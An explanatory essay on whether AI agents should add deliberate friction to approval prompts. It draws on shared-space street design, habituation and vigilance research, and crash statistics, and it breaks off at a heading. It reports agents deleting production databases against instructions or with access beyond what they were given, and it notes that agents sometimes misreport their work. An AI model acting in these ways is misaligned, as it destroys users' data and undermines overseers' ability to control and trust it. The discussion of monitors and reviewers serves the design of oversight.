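# Should AI agents use friction to keep their users alert?

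## What the question is and how agents ask for attention

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps. It takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file, sending a message or buying something, then uses the result to choose the next one. Some of those steps do irreversible damage, so most agents can stop and ask a person first. Some designers want these requests to take as little effort as possible to answer, while others want to make them demanding on purpose so that the person pays attention.

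Suppose a developer is using a coding agent to move a website to a new host. By late afternoon, the agent has asked for permission fifty-nine times, to do things like list a folder, install a package, or rerun the tests. The developer has correctly approved every request. The sixtieth request looks much like the others. It is for a command to remove some duplicates using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud servers from a written description. Because of a setup mistake, the command would delete the live database.

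The afternoon is invented, but the deletion resembles a real one. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a live site and a database with years of course data while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a new website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, traced the loss to a Terraform command that the agent ran.

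In two other deletions, the user's alertness was hardly a factor. Nolan (2025) reported that an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database although its user had told it not to proceed without human approval. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes an agent working for the small software company PocketOS in April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and wiped the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with no human in the loop. A more demanding prompt can help only if the agent prompts the user in the first place.

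### Ways to oversee an agent

The simplest form of oversight is the confirmation prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action before it happens. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The surrounding software forces those stops, whereas other products depend on the model to ask. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which works through a web browser, to seek confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it did so in 91% of the test cases that called for it (OpenAI thinks the true rate is higher), and in all of those that involved a financial transaction.

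Plan approval moves the decision earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the person accepts it. The person can then let the agent run, so that one decision replaces dozens, or go on approving each edit. But a plan is only a description of what will happen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable proxy for the agent's later behaviour.

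Standing permission rules set in advance how an agent handles whole classes of action, such as "always allow the tests," "always ask before publishing code," or "never touch this folder." But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that an "ask" rule leaves each final decision open until the prompt arrives.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask the user. OpenAI lists policies under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. An agent can still do damage inside a sandbox if the limits are too loose. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction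 Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) trace the Replit deletion to a sandbox whose settings let the agent write to production systems during a development task.

An automatic reviewer is a program, usually a second AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and began making it the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal. The reviewer blocks Terraform's "destroy" command and changes to production databases unless the user has clearly authorized them, so a developer today might never see the sixtieth request. The user can still clear many blocks by naming the exact action, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

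The remaining options are to interrupt the agent or review its work afterwards. Users can pause or stop ChatGPT agent at any time, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, but this requires somebody to be watching. Developers can also let an agent edit freely and then read a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after. This suits changes they can reverse, but not the deletion of a database that has no backup.

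Most products combine several of these. Of the 21 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 16 let users limit the agent's scope, 15 had approval prompts and 14 had written policies. None relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That last finding was soon out of date, because OpenAI released an automatic reviewer for Codex the same month, and both it and Claude Code's reviewer check actions against what the user asked for.

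### Five things called friction

Friction here means effort, delay, interruption or uncertainty that a designer deliberately adds to change how a person acts. An approve button that stays grey for ten seconds is an example, but a slow connection is not. The word covers at least five techniques, and evidence for one of them is of little use in judging the others.

A designer can remove cues so that a person cannot tell at a glance what is safe and has to look carefully. Dutch engineers did this to streets by removing kerbs and signs. An agent could do something similar by offering two ways to clear the duplicates without recommending either. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a closely related approach, in which the person chooses among alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting a single proposal.

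Delay and physical effort make the user's response slower or more laborious without changing the information. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built two examples for an ordinary chatbot. One blurred the reply unless the user held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, which takes both hands. The other showed the text for fifteen seconds at a time. For an agent, the equivalent is an approve button that the developer must hold down.

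Cognitive forcing makes the person think or answer before seeing the AI's answer. In another of Chen and Gero's designs, users had to draft their own reply before the chatbot's appeared. An agent could ask the developer to type which database the Terraform command will touch, and only then show its own answer.

Interrupting with evidence means stopping the person to show them something that bears on the decision. Ordinary prompts often fail to do this. In 31 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A better prompt for the developer would read, "This deletes the live database, and the last backup is nine days old." *Let the Agent Do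 It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises the difficulty that even a full description of the action is sometimes not enough, because the information that matters may be elsewhere, such as in earlier steps. Claude Code already gathers some evidence of this sort. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the automatic reviewer.

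Last, a system can require proof of attention before it continues. When ChatGPT agent is logged into an email or bank account, OpenAI's "Watch Mode" stops it if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI tells customers that the agent in its Atlas browser also pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching.

Chen and Gero's results are a reason to distinguish between these devices. They tested six designs on 24 people doing short writing tasks with a chatbot. All six increased workload, time spent and the sense of owning the text, but what people remembered varied between designs. Effort spent on the task helped, while effort spent managing the interface got in the way. Because writing with a chatbot is very different from approving a command, these results are more a reason to use the word "friction" carefully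 than a finding about agents.

### What friction is meant to do

The obvious purpose of friction is to catch errors, as when the developer notices the word "destroy" and refuses. Friction may also exist to record authorization. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms share a logic in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Even if the person read nothing, a click records who approved the action and perhaps who takes the blame.

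Preserving skill takes longer. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task without AI at regular intervals, so that they can still recognize a bad result. This practice might be worth the time even if it catches no errors that day. Friction can also simply slow the pace, so that an agent does less before somebody looks. A forced ten-second wait does this whether or not the developer reads the command. A design can therefore succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others, and much of the disagreement about whether friction "works" seems to arise because people don't say which aim they mean.

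Researchers also disagree on the question. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an automated system weakens the skills people need to supervise it, so designers should build in points where the person must do some mental work. They also fear that if developers train models on tired people's approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that invite more approvals. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test any of its proposed remedies.

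Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) have the opposite aim in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an OpenAI post with a section headed "Approval friction harms security". They argue that frequent prompts drive users to switch off all restrictions, or to write rules so broad that they permit almost anything. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that begins with "python". On this view, designers protect people best by asking them rarely and letting software handle the rest. OpenAI sells the agent, and fewer interruptions make it more useful, but users do have these ways around the prompts.

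The two camps agree more than their wording suggests. Trębacz and colleagues criticize frequent prompts about mundane actions, which Mitchell and colleagues also want to reduce, by batching requests and automating checks. Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The camps disagree about whether a person spared the other fifty-nine requests will be fresher or out of practice when the rare serious one arrives.

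### Presence, clicks and attention

To settle that, researchers have to measure active attention, which means examining the matter well enough that a problem would change the decision. The convenient measures record less than this. Watch Mode detects whether the conversation is open and the user is active, and an approval log records clicks. A developer who approves the sixtieth request from habit would satisfy both measures without examining the request. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described slipping into habitual approval themselves, and the study warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since habit or a deadline produces the same record.

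Mitchell and colleagues list indirect signs, such as review times that shrink while approval rates hold steady, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether the person catches it. That comes close to the definition, though people who expect planted errors may behave differently.

Some terms from the study of detection help state the difficulty precisely. A hit is a dangerous request that the reviewer refuses, and a miss is one that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a harmless request that the reviewer refuses. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous.

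Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for an early two-stage version of its automatic reviewer. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the slower second stage added, the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked only 0.4% of ordinary ones. The miss rates are rough because they rest on just 52 real cases. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%.

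| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 9 | about 1 | about 849 |
| Both stages | about 8 | about 2 | about 40 |
| A person who approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first stage catches the most danger, but only about one in a hundred of its blocks is correct. With both stages, about one in six is correct. Out of 10,000 requests, a person who approves everything makes the right call on 9,990. A perfectly careful person would approve only those 9,990, so their approval rates differ by just a tenth of a percentage point. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's prompts is therefore not enough on its own to show that people have stopped reading. At sixty requests a day, the developer would meet a dangerous one about every seventeen days, which gives them little reason to stay alert.

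Filtering changes these odds. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. The automatic reviewer refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Users who are asked three questions instead of 720 have far more time for each, and each question is probably more likely to matter. But the base rate can't be worked out from the seven refusals, because some may be false alarms and no person saw the actions that the reviewer wrongly let through.

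### The kinds of evidence

No single field has tested all this, so the evidence comes from several, each with its own limits. Rebuilt streets show how people behave when their own safety is at stake, but engineers change many things about a street at once, and a street they chose for its bad record may have improved without the changes. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause by assigning people to conditions at random, but they usually last about an hour and put little at risk. Studies of browser warnings and hospital alerts cover huge numbers of real decisions by people who have seen the same message many times before. Driver monitoring is the longest-running test of requiring proof of attention, in a task where a lapse can kill within seconds.

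Experiments with AI agents most closely resemble the developer's afternoon. Researchers can plant a dangerous request and count who refuses it, although participants know they are in a study and seldom have their own database at stake. Usage records cover months of real work but don't reliably show which requests should have been refused. Researchers can also use mathematical models to calculate how often an agent should ask, given the base rate of dangerous requests, the burden of each interruption and a rule for how attention fades. The reliability of the answer depends on whether anyone has measured those three things.

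## Why uncertainty might keep people alert, and why the effect might fade

The idea that uncertainty makes people careful owes a lot to Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer. In the mid-1980s he went to the village of Oudehaske, where cars had killed two children. *The Traffic Guru* (Vanderbilt, 2008) recounts that he removed signs, tore out kerbs and replaced the asphalt with red paving brick. The road looked five metres wide, but cars could also drive on the slightly curved grey gutters along each side, which made it six. Drivers could no longer tell which part of the street was theirs, and they slowed down.

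Monderman thought traffic signs discouraged thinking. Project for Public Spaces' *Hans Monderman* quotes his view that drivers on a wide road full of signs conclude that nothing can happen to them as long as they obey. Without signs, they have to watch other people and work out who goes first. After he rebuilt a busy junction in the town of Drachten, residents said in surveys that it felt more dangerous. He was pleased, and told Vanderbilt he would have changed the design immediately if they had not felt less secure.

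In *Shared Space*, the British architect Ben Hamilton-Baillie compares such streets to an ice rink. Beginners keep to the outside and faster skaters to the inside, and hardly anyone enforces a rule, though somebody who had never seen a rink would expect constant collisions. The comparison shows that people can coordinate without instructions, but skaters, unlike a lorry and a pedestrian, are roughly equal in weight and speed.

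Hamilton-Baillie drew on the work of John Adams, a geographer at University College London. *Risky Business* (Adams, 1999) describes a "risk thermostat", in which people weigh their appetite for risk, which depends partly on the rewards, against the danger they perceive. Drivers speed up when a road seems safer than they require and take more care when it seems more dangerous. Their own and other people's accidents then change how dangerous the road seems. Adams mostly uses the model to argue against safety measures. He notes that climbers with ropes attempt moves they would avoid without them. He also quotes Leonard Evans of General Motors, who reported that every driver he had asked said they would drive more carefully in a car full of explosives set to go off on impact.

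Shared space relies on the same process in the other direction, with drivers responding to danger by taking more care. In *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design*, Edquist and Corben (2012) call this positive behavioural adaptation. They call the adaptation negative when drivers offset a safety improvement by taking less care.

*Myth Inflation* quotes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety calling the thermostat idea "a stretch". Even if Adams is right, his model doesn't imply that shared space makes anyone safer. If people always returned to the same level of risk, their extra care would only cancel out the extra danger. Edquist and Corben found no consistent rise or fall in crashes on such streets, which fits this explanation and several others. Under his model, a street becomes safer only if it looks more dangerous than it is. The road at Oudehaske did,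 because it looked a metre narrower than the space available.

### The premises and the objections to them

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The person perceives the uncertainty.
2. The person bears some of the risk.
3. The person has a cheap response, such as slowing down.
4. The person gets quick feedback.
5. The person does not get used to the uncertainty.

There is decent evidence that drivers perceive some kinds of uncertainty. In an earlier review that Edquist and Corben summarize, drivers sped up when a road had clearer centre or edge lines, and slowed down when it was narrow or just looked narrow. They also slowed down where they could not see far ahead, but not enough to react in time to a hazard coming out of the hidden area.

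A driver can slow down a lot and still end up less safe. A car's stopping distance is its speed times the driver's reaction time, plus the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate. If the driver reacts in 1.4 seconds and brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 39 metres to stop from 30 mph. A driver who can see 60 metres ahead then has 21 metres to spare. If a bend cuts the view to 20 metres and the driver slows to 20 mph, the car needs just over 21 metres, so it would hit anyone who steps out at the edge of the driver's view. Young drivers may do worse, since Edquist and Corben cite research that young drivers underestimate risks and don't adapt how they scan a complicated road.

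Drivers bear some of the risk. Adams lists what a driver on a bend might fear, including death, repair bills, a lost licence and embarrassment. But he also describes a truck driver and a cyclist who share a road on grossly unequal terms, because the cyclist can suffer great harm and inflict almost none. He compares the truck driver to people who make decisions about product or workplace safety and are "well insulated" from the results. Every driver in a street shared with pedestrians is to some extent in the truck driver's position, so much of their caution has to come from conscience and the law.

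Slowing down is an unusually good response. It delays the driver by a few seconds, and it helps even against hazards the driver has not identified, because it gives everyone more time and softens any impact. Some drivers still won't slow down. Monderman told Vanderbilt that a small part of society does not accept rules or social structures, and that changing this was not a traffic engineer's job. Edquist and Corben worry that such drivers could spread their habits. Many drivers feel pressure to keep up with the cars around them, so a large enough minority of fast drivers could make speeding normal on a street that no longer has crossings to protect pedestrians.

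On a busy street, a driver sees within a second or so whether a pedestrian steps out or hangs back. TransportXtra's *Eye contact rarely used to negotiate in shared space* reports that researchers for the British transport ministry saw no instance of drivers and pedestrians settling the matter by eye contact, although advocates often said that they do. They presumably read each other's speed and position. Drivers get much poorer feedback about danger, because crashes are rare, so one who hurries through every morning will mostly learn that hurrying is fine.

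The last premise is the most doubtful. Edquist and Corben cite studies of railway level crossings, where drivers and pedestrians who know the crossing are less likely to look for trains and more likely to ignore a warning that one is coming. They suggest that caution in shared space might wear off in the same way. The Department for Transport's *Shared Space* (2011), guidance that the British government has since withdrawn, gives a reason it might last. Pedestrians in such a street move about as they like, so the driver faces a different scene each time and has to stay aware. Hamilton-Baillie saw few signs that courtesy at the Drachten junction was fading, though he was a leading promoter of these schemes and had only a few years of experience there to go on.

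Both sides could be right about their own example. People nearly always see somebody in the way when they look around a busy square, but they rarely see a train when they check a quiet level crossing. If that explains the difference, how long people stay cautious depends mainly on how often they find something when they look, and uncertainty alone does little to keep them cautious.

### Why attention fades

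Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer's *Habituation* (1966) describes its regular features, drawing largely on animal experiments. The response weakens faster when the signal is more frequent or fainter. It recovers after a pause, but weakens more quickly with each new round of repetition. A different, strong signal can restore it. People do not choose to habituate, so telling them to read every prompt carefully may achieve little. The theory supports making prompts rarer and more varied, though people may get used to the variety too.

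Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Somebody with several things to do shifts attention to the other tasks and misses the system's rare failures. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. On this account, a developer who answers email while the agent works is at risk of complacency, and a prompt that takes more effort helps only if it pulls attention back from the email.

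Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person who checks a very reliable system only occasionally may be dividing their time sensibly, and will still miss some failures. To show that somebody checks too little, researchers first have to work out how much checking would be right. The same objection applies to approval fatigue. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and most damage is easy to undo, reading all thousand closely could waste the developer's time, though it probably wouldn't if the dangerous request would delete the only copy of a database.

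Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made a broader argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring a machine when very little happens. Their manual skills also fade without use, and an operator who hasn't been running the plant doesn't have an up-to-date picture of its state. Yet the machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents, claiming that oversight wears down the overseer.

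Bainbridge's argument only partly supports friction. It is a reason to have people practise the underlying work and to show them the state of the system before they must decide, but making a developer hold down an approve button does neither.

### Boredom or depleted resources

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Laboratory studies have measured it since the 1940s, but psychologists disagree about the cause.

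Some researchers blame boredom for lapses in attention. In *"Oops!"* (1997), Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues attributed lapses in a dull, repetitive task to a drift into automatic responding. If that is right, the watcher has attention to spare, but the task fails to hold it. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued instead that continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. They pointed out that people rate these tasks as demanding and stressful. Those ratings don't quite settle the matter, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring is also hard work.

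The two accounts predict different effects of friction. Suppose an agent asks the developer a short question about every tenth command, such as which server it will change. If boredom causes the decrement, the questions should break the monotony and help the developer catch more errors late in the day. If depletion causes it, the questions should use up some of the developer's remaining attention and leave them catching fewer errors, so a rest or a shorter shift would be better. Both accounts can explain why breaks help, so experiments with breaks do little to distinguish them. Experiments that add work are more informative, provided the work concerns the thing being watched, because an unrelated puzzle could relieve boredom but also distract the developer from the command.

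Vigilance research also applies better to monitoring a running agent than to answering confirmation prompts. A developer who lets an agent run and watches the screen for trouble is doing something close to the laboratory task. A confirmation prompt stops the agent and alerts the developer, who therefore doesn't need to watch for it. The danger with prompts is habituation, in which the developer sees the prompt but doesn't read it.

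### The driver and the agent's user

When Monderman took away the signs, drivers could still see the children, the shops and the oncoming cars. An agent's user may see nothing until the software shows it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the record of an agent's work as dense, fast-growing and spread across components that can change or disappear, and they note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. If a designer strips the explanation from a prompt, the user has only a line of code to look at. Removing cues is therefore the part of shared space that transfers worst to agents. Interrupting users with evidence seems closer to what Monderman wanted, because it shows them the situation they have to judge.

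An agent could copy the trick at Oudehaske more literally by making a prompt look more alarming than the action deserves. But drivers there had no easy way to discover the extra metre, whereas a user who approves twenty alarming requests and sees no harm has good reason to discount the next one.

Users bear very different shares of the risk from an agent's actions. Alexey Grigorev, whose course database Claude Code deleted, had good reason to care about the command. An employee who lets an agent email a customer list to the wrong address may face an awkward meeting, while the customers lose their privacy. That employee is like Adams's truck driver. Adams says in *Thinking Streets* that shared space assumes a road user who is "responsible, alert and responsive to evidence of safety or danger". A prompt could name the people whom the action would affect, but this only works on users who care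 about them.

The comparison with driving is also weak because developers often have no equally easy way to reduce the risk. A driver can slow down by any amount, which helps even if they don't know what the hazard is. Waiting ten seconds before approving a deletion doesn't make it any less destructive. The developer has to find out what the command does, which can take several minutes, or refuse it and hold up the work, whereas approving it takes one keystroke. Some tools do offer something closer to braking. Terraform can list its planned changes before making them, and an agent could take a backup first or try the command on a copy. Like driving more slowly, these steps reduce the damage from mistakes that nobody has spotted.

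The agent's user sometimes gets feedback faster than the driver does, as when a deleted website goes offline at once. But a leaked password or a subtle error in the accounts may not come to light for months, if ever, and by then the user is unlikely to connect it with a particular click. Meanwhile, the agent continues its work as soon as the user approves an action, so the user learns that approving is convenient well before learning, if ever, that an approval was wrong.

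Another difference is that a driver has to steer the whole time and will soon leave the road if they stop paying attention. An agent keeps working without its user, who usually bought it to be free to do something else. In this respect, the user is more like Bainbridge's plant operator than a driver in Drachten.

A developer who gets sixty harmless requests a day may get used to the uncertainty and stop checking carefully, as people may stop looking for trains at a quiet level crossing, because checking almost never turns up a problem. An automatic reviewer that handled some of the requests could help the developer stay alert, but only if a fair share of those it still passed on contained something to refuse or correct.

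## What happened on streets rebuilt as shared space

The best-known shared space is the Laweiplein, a busy junction in Drachten that residents found more dangerous after Hans Monderman rebuilt it. He replaced a crossroads controlled by traffic lights with a brick-paved square that had fountains, informal crossings and very few signs. Edquist and Corben report that daily traffic grew from about 18,000 vehicles in 2000 to about 22,000 in 2005, while the average delay fell from 50 seconds to between 15 and 30. Crashes fell from 31 in the three years before the work to four in the three years after it, and none of the four injured anyone.

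Sources disagree about when the junction was rebuilt. Moody and Melia (2011), in *Shared Space – Implications of Recent Research for Transport Policy*, date the scheme to 2000, and Broer (2008), in *Shared Space en de fietser*, to 2001. The official evaluation, which a Dutch university of applied sciences published in 2007, gives the rebuilding period as 2001 to 2003, which fits its use of people surveyed in 2000 as the "before" group. Edquist and Corben print a year-by-year list that puts the rebuilding in 1999 to 2001, but the list seems to be two years early, because moving every entry forward by two years reproduces the evaluation's three-year totals exactly. On the corrected dates, the junction had 9, 13 and 9 crashes in the years before the work, 4, 10 and 3 during it, and 1, 1 and 2 afterwards.

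The Laweiplein is also a roundabout. Broer, who visited it for a Dutch cycling magazine, compared it with the standard Dutch design and found only modest differences. It has four signs instead of about twenty, no separate cycle path and a slightly smaller central island. But triangles painted on the road still show that drivers must give way to cyclists, so drivers have little doubt about who goes first.

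That makes the crash figures hard to credit to shared space, because ordinary roundabouts also prevent many crashes. *Which intersection types are safest?*, from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, ranks roundabouts as the safest kind of junction and junctions with traffic lights as generally less safe than other kinds. When one set of Dutch junctions was converted to roundabouts, crashes fell by 47% and casualties by 71% after correction for the general trend, though casualties among cyclists fell by only 30%. With the same average reduction in crashes, the Laweiplein's 31 would have fallen to about 16.

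Four is so far below 16 that chance alone would rarely explain the gap. The missing signs may have helped, or the tight circle may have slowed drivers more than usual. The counting may also have changed, since 27 of the 31 earlier crashes damaged only vehicles, and police records often miss such crashes. Nobody built an ordinary roundabout at a similar junction nearby for comparison, so there is no good way to tell how much each factor contributed.

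### A junction without the roundabout

Another junction in Drachten, where De Drift meets the Kaden, is a better test of Monderman's idea. In 1998, engineers removed the traffic lights and signs and paved the whole junction at one level. Drivers and cyclists had only the basic rules of Dutch traffic, such as giving way to whoever comes from the right. About 15,000 vehicles and 7,000 bicycles use the junction every day. The town's head of traffic called that volume roughly the most that people can handle without regulation, and Monderman described the junction as harder than any of his other projects.

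When Broer watched the junction one afternoon, some cyclists rode boldly into the traffic, while others hesitated for minutes or went to the zebra crossing that residents had asked for. Otto van Boggelen, a cycling specialist who went with her, thought the strongest got their way. A provincial official disagreed and walked backwards across the junction to show that drivers would stop for him, which they did.

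The table compares these two junctions with the Rijksstraatweg, a shopping street in Haren that engineers rebuilt in 2003. The numbers come from Edquist and Corben.

| Site | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laweiplein | 31 crashes in 3 years, 4 with injuries | 4 in 3 years, none with injuries |
| Rijksstraatweg | 35 in 3 years, 3 with injuries | 17 in 3 years, none with injuries |
| De Drift and Kaden | 20 in 4 years, 1 with injuries | 16 in the first 4 years, 3 with injuries; 21 in the next 4, 6 with injuries |

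The most ambiguous of the three junctions has the worst record. Its total number of crashes hardly changed, but injury crashes rose from one to three and then to six, and most of them involved cyclists. The numbers are so small that the rise may be chance. If the risk had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as one against six would still occur about one time in eight. But there is no sign here that removing the cues made cyclists safer.

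The results from Haren are more encouraging. Crashes halved even though no roundabout replaced traffic lights, and the fall is larger than chance would usually produce. But the street also has a 30 km/h limit, parking bans and zebra crossings, none of which depends on ambiguity. In the three years after the work, crashes rose from four to six to seven. This could mean that drivers' caution was fading, but chance could easily produce the same pattern.

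### Reviews of many streets

Edquist and Corben gathered crash data for 18 streets and junctions, mostly in the Netherlands and Britain, and found that some improved while others got worse. In the Dutch village of Opeinde, collisions fell from 32 in five years, one of them fatal, to six in three years, with no injuries. Engineers there had also narrowed the road from nine metres to six. At a junction in Oosterwolde, crashes rose from eight in five years, all without injuries, to nine in three years, one of them serious. In Makkinga, crashes at two small junctions rose from two to five even though the council had cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. Many of these places had so few crashes to begin with that a few extra in one winter could reverse the result.

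In a Norwegian analysis that Edquist and Corben summarize, Michael Sørensen combined 24 sites from ten studies and estimated that crashes fell by 17%, with an uncertainty range from a 40% fall to a 14% rise. He judged that only six of the 24 sites were really shared spaces, and their results differed so much that he could not calculate a combined effect for them.

One of the other 18 was Kensington High Street in London, where the council removed railings and many signs but kept the kerbs and traffic lights. Crashes per year fell by 48.6% after the work, according to provisional figures. But crashes across the borough fell by 37.2% over the same period, perhaps partly because London had begun charging drivers to enter the centre. Relative to the borough's trend, crashes on the street fell by about 18%. Pedestrians did better than the borough average and cyclists did slightly worse. Few shared-space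 evaluations include a comparison like this, so it is hard to know how many of the other reported successes would also shrink.

SWOV's *Is Shared Space a safe solution for pedestrians and cyclists?* states that nobody has established scientifically whether shared space is safer than a traditional design. The institute wants a proper evaluation before shared space is widely introduced.

### Two sets of figures from Ashford

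In 2007 and 2008, Kent County Council rebuilt the ring road around the centre of Ashford, a town in south-east England, and turned part of it into shared space. The press later published two very different crash counts. Highways Magazine's *Shared space cuts accidents in Kent* gives 61 collisions with injuries from January 2004 to December 2006, and 36 from December 2008 to November 2011. Local Transport Today's *Councillors highlight safety benefits of town's shared space* (2012) gives 14 in the three years before the scheme and seven in the three years after.

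The larger counts almost certainly cover the whole ring road. Haratbar (2009), in *Ashford Ring Road Alterations*, a report to the council's highways board, put the ring's total at 48 over a slightly earlier three-year period, much closer to 61 than to 14. The smaller counts appear to cover only the shared-space streets, which make up about a third of the ring according to Road Safety GB's *Shared space scheme reduces speed and injuries* (2010). The rest became two-way but kept a conventional layout. Even so, both Highways Magazine and the BBC's *'Fewer injuries' in Ashford shared space road scheme* attributed the 41% fall on the whole ring to shared space.

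If the rebuilding had no effect and nothing else changed, each crash was as likely to have happened in the later three years as in the earlier three. The chance of the whole ring's 97 crashes splitting at least as unevenly as 61 and 36 would then be about 0.01. For the 21 crashes on the shared-space streets, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 and seven would be about 0.19. So the fall on the whole ring is probably not just luck, while the fall on the shared-space streets easily could be, although it is larger in percentage terms.

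The test assumes that nothing else changed, but a lot did. British roads were getting safer anyway. Edquist and Corben cite an official estimate that the national trend alone would have cut casualties on a group of urban streets by about 17%. If Ashford had followed the same trend, injury crashes on the ring road would have fallen from 61 to about 51 without the rebuild. Allowing for that raises the 0.01 to about 0.1 and the 0.19 to about 0.4.

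Subtracting the figures for the shared-space streets from those for the whole ring leaves figures for the streets with a conventional layout, which can serve as a rough comparison group.

| Part of the ring road | Injury crashes before | Injury crashes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-space streets | 14 | 7 | −50% |
| Conventional streets | 47 | 29 | −38% |
| Whole ring | 61 | 36 | −41% |

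The subtraction is approximate, because the two counts may not cover the same months, but it suggests that most of the improvement happened on both kinds of street. With so few crashes, the gap between 50% and 38% is compatible with shared space preventing many more injuries than the conventional layout, or fewer.

Traffic fell too. Haratbar reports that Elwick Road, which was central to the scheme, had carried about 19,000 vehicles a day. By 2009, the square there carried about 11,000. If injury crashes fell in proportion to traffic, they would have dropped from 14 to about eight for that reason alone, and drivers' state of mind would explain almost none of the decline. Some of the traffic had presumably moved to other roads, where it could still cause injuries.

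Regression to the mean is another reason for caution, because places picked for an unusually bad record tend to look better later without any treatment. If a thousand identical streets each average ten injury crashes every three years, about 135 of them will have 14 or more in a given three years by luck alone, and those will average about 15. If a council rebuilds only those streets and the work has no effect, they will still average ten over the next three years, a fall of about a third.

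This is a serious problem for Oudehaske, which got its red paving because cars had killed two children there. It is probably a smaller one in Ashford, where the council mainly wanted to make room for the town to grow. But the council's figure of a 41% fall depends a good deal on which earlier years it used. It chose the three calendar years from 2004, which had 61 injury crashes, and this was sensible because work began in January 2007. The three years to October 2005 had 48. A fall from 48 to 36 is only 25%, and chance would produce a fall at least that large nearly a quarter of the time.

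Even a perfectly measured fall would leave its cause uncertain, because traffic also slowed down. The old road had three or four lanes of one-way traffic, a 40 mph limit and, according to the project manager, average speeds well above that. The new one had two lanes and a 20 mph limit, and the median speed over a week of measurements in December 2008 was about 21 mph. Halving a car's speed removes three quarters of its kinetic energy, so pedestrians would be much safer whether or not drivers were paying more attention.

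KentOnline nevertheless reported that an official spokesman believed drivers and pedestrians were "being more careful". His evidence was that nobody had reported an injury in the main square since it opened, though he acknowledged that people had been speeding there. In 2010, a councillor still called the area accident-free, but Edquist and Corben note that police figures obtained by a local newspaper showed three crashes in 2009 and three in 2010.

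### Who gave way

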